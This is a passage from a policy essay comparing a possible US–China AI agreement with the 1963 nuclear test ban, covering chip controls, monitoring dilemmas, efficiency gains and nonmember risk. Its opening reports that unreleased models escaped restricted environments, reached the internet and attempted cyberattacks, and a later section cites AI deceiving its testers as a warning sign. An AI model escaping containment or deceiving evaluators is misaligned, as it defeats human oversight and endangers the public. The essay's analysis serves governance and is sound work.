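MIRI's draft assumes that China would help to lead the coalition. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) consider how to get China to agree to a deal at all. They wrote soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Unreleased models had recently escaped the restricted environments where companies ran them, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks.

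Goldstein and Salib argue that China will reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If both countries slow down equally, the American lead remains. France and China had a similar objection to the 1963 treaty. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's progress, to encourage a deal that binds both sides. Under that threat, China could expect to fall further behind if it refused, rather than continue a race it might win.

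The most obvious way to slow China's AI development is to restrict its access to chips. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes an impasse between the two countries in May 2026 over sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. But a threat to tighten restrictions could fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and Chinese companies have begun making their own AI chips. Tighter restrictions would give them more reason to do so. China would also have to believe that Washington would lift the restrictions in return for a deal. The United States has limited chip exports to China since 2022, so Chinese leaders may expect the limits to continue whatever they sign.

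A threat also does not remove China's objection to being second, but the terms of the deal could. Under a fixed limit such as MIRI's, the leader has to stop and the country behind can catch up, so Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up the American lead. A deal that slowed both countries by the same proportion would preserve that lead. The United States could therefore make a deal more attractive to China by accepting a fixed limit, but it would have to give up the advantage that makes the threat possible.

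Kennedy's failure to win over de Gaulle suggests that an American attempt to win over China could also fail, although Kennedy offered help rather than making a threat. If China's leaders value their independence in AI as de Gaulle did in nuclear weapons, they may choose slower progress over American terms.

### What the two governments have agreed

President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese spokesman said afterward that they had agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said much the same, but CSIS noted that the US government had issued no matching statement. American and Chinese teams discussed AI again during trade consultations just before the next summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US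 teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

At that summit, in Washington in late September, both governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the AI dialogue. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole, so the American name does not mean that the two governments had agreed to discuss the kind of system MIRI fears.

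Trump and Xi did not seem equally worried about AI. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. But the summit left the competition over technology unresolved, as ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes. In November Bessent said the dialogue had been launched, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

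An incident channel could still be a first step toward limits. MIRI's plan for building up to a full agreement starts with joint declarations, then adds secure communication between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but they had already been negotiating a test ban for eight years. The United States and China have not publicly begun to negotiate a limit on AI.

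### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Any limit would need monitoring, because neither country would trust the other's word. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder.

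Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, imagines a fairly modest deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, but neither would have to stop developing AI. Even this would expose secrets. To check a declared run, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how it connects them and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can expand its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work.

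AI increases the risk that monitoring will expose secrets, because the software that detects a violation can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Routine reports on chip use, combined with satellite images and hiring records, could reveal a company's development schedule. Governments also have to consider what a rival might learn from the same data years later with better AI.

Daley describes a cycle in which a country that fears spying gives inspectors less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. In the other country, opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitoring system can therefore leave the two sides further from agreement.

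The test ban talks give this argument some support. The superpowers reached a deal in 1963 only by leaving out underground tests, which would have required inspections. Opponents of a complete ban later argued that no monitoring would be good enough, because a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity, a technique called decoupling. Decoupling was real, but how much it mattered depended on assumptions about geology and construction that each side could choose to suit its case.

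The joint American and Soviet measurements of 1988 are evidence against Daley's argument, because they helped both governments ratify the 150-kiloton limit. But the scientists measured a single quantity at sites used only for testing, whereas an AI data center may serve customers, researchers and spies at once. Daley's cycle is a prediction, since no country has yet tried to negotiate AI monitoring. As remedies, he proposes systems that reveal only whether a country is complying, and joint testing of those systems before negotiators take fixed positions.

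His argument also suggests that a country might stay out of an agreement without wanting to break its limits. Under MIRI's draft, for example, a French company planning a training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP would have to give inspectors supervised access to all of its code and data. The coalition would share information about the run with the United States and China, home to the French company's main competitors.

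### How far the comparison with 1963 holds

AI training differs from atmospheric nuclear testing on most of the points that made the 1963 treaty work despite its outsiders.

| | Atmospheric testing in 1963 | Large AI training runs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | Four states, with China about a year away | A few countries at the frontier, probably dozens at $10^{24}$ FLOP |
| How quickly outsiders catch up | Years | Months for China, perhaps a couple of years for the next country |
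| What other countries can see | The test itself | Large data centers, but not what they are computing |
| Harm across borders | Measurable fallout that grows with each test | Disputed, but possibly worldwide from a single system |

The number of states able to exceed a limit on AI training depends on where the limit is set. Very few companies can train the world's best models. But according to Scher and colleagues, a thousand H100s could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about twelve days and would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices. Many governments and companies could afford that if they could get the chips. In 1963 three states accounted for nearly all atmospheric testing, but a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would have to cover many more actors.

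Outsiders are also much closer behind in AI than they were in nuclear weapons. France and China each took years to go from a first nuclear test to a hydrogen bomb. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, they thought the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

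Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it easier still to catch up. The best ones come from Chinese companies and trail the strongest American models by some months. An agreement without China would therefore be much closer to a test ban without the Soviet Union than to one without France. The second-strongest competitor would be free to continue, and its companies could give their results to everyone else.

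France would be a smaller outsider, but it could still matter. The Paris company Mistral trains large models and has released the weights of several, so it could plausibly be the next competitor. France would be more vulnerable than China to a chip cutoff because it has no comparable chip industry, but Washington would find it harder to impose one on an ally.

Governments can detect some AI activity in other countries. The chips in a data center with 100,000 H100s use about 70 megawatts, and satellites can spot the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. AI training is more like an underground nuclear test than an atmospheric one, because a foreign government may need access to a data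 center to know whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

The most important difference may be the kind of harm. French and Chinese tests added fallout roughly in proportion to their size, so the treaty could prevent most of the damage even though the two countries never joined. Some harms from AI may be similar. If each additional powerful model brings a few more cyberattacks, for example, an agreement between the two largest developers would prevent many of them.

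But if one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, it matters little how much of the world's AI development the agreement covers. Suppose that each outsider has a 5 percent chance per year of building such a system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ outsiders does so within $t$ years is

$$1 - 0.95^{nt}$$

If each country outside an AI treaty had an independent 5 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be 40 percent with one such country and 79 percent with three. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the true figure could be far lower. The calculation shows why people who fear such a disaster want to include every country, while a treaty on fallout could leave some out.

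States could also gain more by staying out of an AI agreement than they did by staying out of the test ban. When the superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, France and China got cleaner air but did not overtake them, because the superpowers kept developing weapons through underground tests. If the United States and China stopped advancing their AI, a country that continued could take the lead.

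### What the limits would still allow

The superpowers agreed to the 1963 treaty partly because they could still test underground. Limits on AI would also leave some activities legal. Under MIRI's draft, members could run existing models, train small ones without permission and, with approval, build systems for particular uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The deal Daley imagines would allow almost anything a country declared.

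More efficient training methods could have much the same effect as underground testing did, by letting developers keep making progress within the rules. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that improved algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result about sixfold each year. Suppose that a result needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today. After $t$ years it would need

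$$\frac{10^{26}}{6^t}$$

This falls to $10^{24}$ when $6^t = 100$, so

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 6} \approx 2.6 \text{ years}$$

A limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would then allow a model that would have needed 100 times that much compute when the limit took effect. Scher and colleagues used an earlier estimate of threefold a year, under which the limit would still weaken, but more slowly.

| Yearly improvement | Time to fall from $10^{26}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to fall from $10^{26}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP |
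|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |

The last column matters because MIRI's draft requires no monitoring below $10^{22}$ FLOP. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in about a week. If the sixfold rate continued, in just over five years someone with $500,000 of 2025 hardware could match a result that now takes one of the largest training runs. The 150-kiloton limit did not weaken in this way, because 150 kilotons was the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1974.

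These rates are averages and may not continue. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Developers can also improve a model in ways that a limit on training does not cover, such as giving it more computing time to work on each problem.

The coalition could lower its limits as methods improved. If they improved sixfold a year, it would have to cut the limits 36-fold every two years, and each cut would cover smaller companies and smaller groups of chips, which are harder to find. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, so their draft bans research on efficiency as well as large training runs, even though they call such bans "normally a bad idea".

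A research ban would depend heavily on the cooperation of states outside it. If researchers in a nonmember country published a better training method, anyone could use it, including people secretly breaking the rules in member countries. A nonmember could therefore weaken the ban everywhere without training a large model. French and Chinese nuclear tests did not have this effect, because their results were secret and the superpowers already had hydrogen bombs.

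### Would an agreement between two powers be enough?

Shlomit Wagman, who formerly led Israel's authority against money laundering, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) for starting with those two countries. Wagman thinks they need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. They would choose warning signs in advance rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. If AI began doing much more AI research by itself, for example, or became better at deceiving its testers, both countries would slow or pause particular kinds of work. Monitoring would not have to be perfect if it made cheating risky and expensive enough.

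The history of the test ban supports starting an AI agreement without every capable country. The 1963 treaty could take effect without France because Khrushchev dropped the clause that required a French signature. If an AI agreement had to wait for all capable countries, any of them could delay it, as nine states still do with the CTBT. The United States and China do most advanced AI development, so an agreement between them would have a large effect from the start.

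Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to every country, because a single superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. But they would also begin with the United States and China and expect other countries to follow. They differ from supporters of a two-power agreement mainly over how long it could last without enforcement elsewhere. They estimate a couple of years for a complete halt, which might be long enough to bring in France and the countries that control the chip supply, but probably not if negotiations took as long as the test ban's.

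Other critics doubt that nuclear history is a good guide at all. Daley uses it to study monitoring but calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each superpower could destroy the other and neither expected to escape that danger. A country that expects a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance has much less reason to accept limits, or even to let a rival see how far ahead it is. Unlike atmospheric bomb tests, AI also makes money. And people who think, as Trump apparently does, that AI poses no threat to humanity see no shared danger that would justify limits.

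These objections matter most when using the 1963 treaty to predict whether the United States and China will agree. They matter less for designing an agreement, because negotiators would still have to decide how many states must ratify it and what members may do about states that don't.
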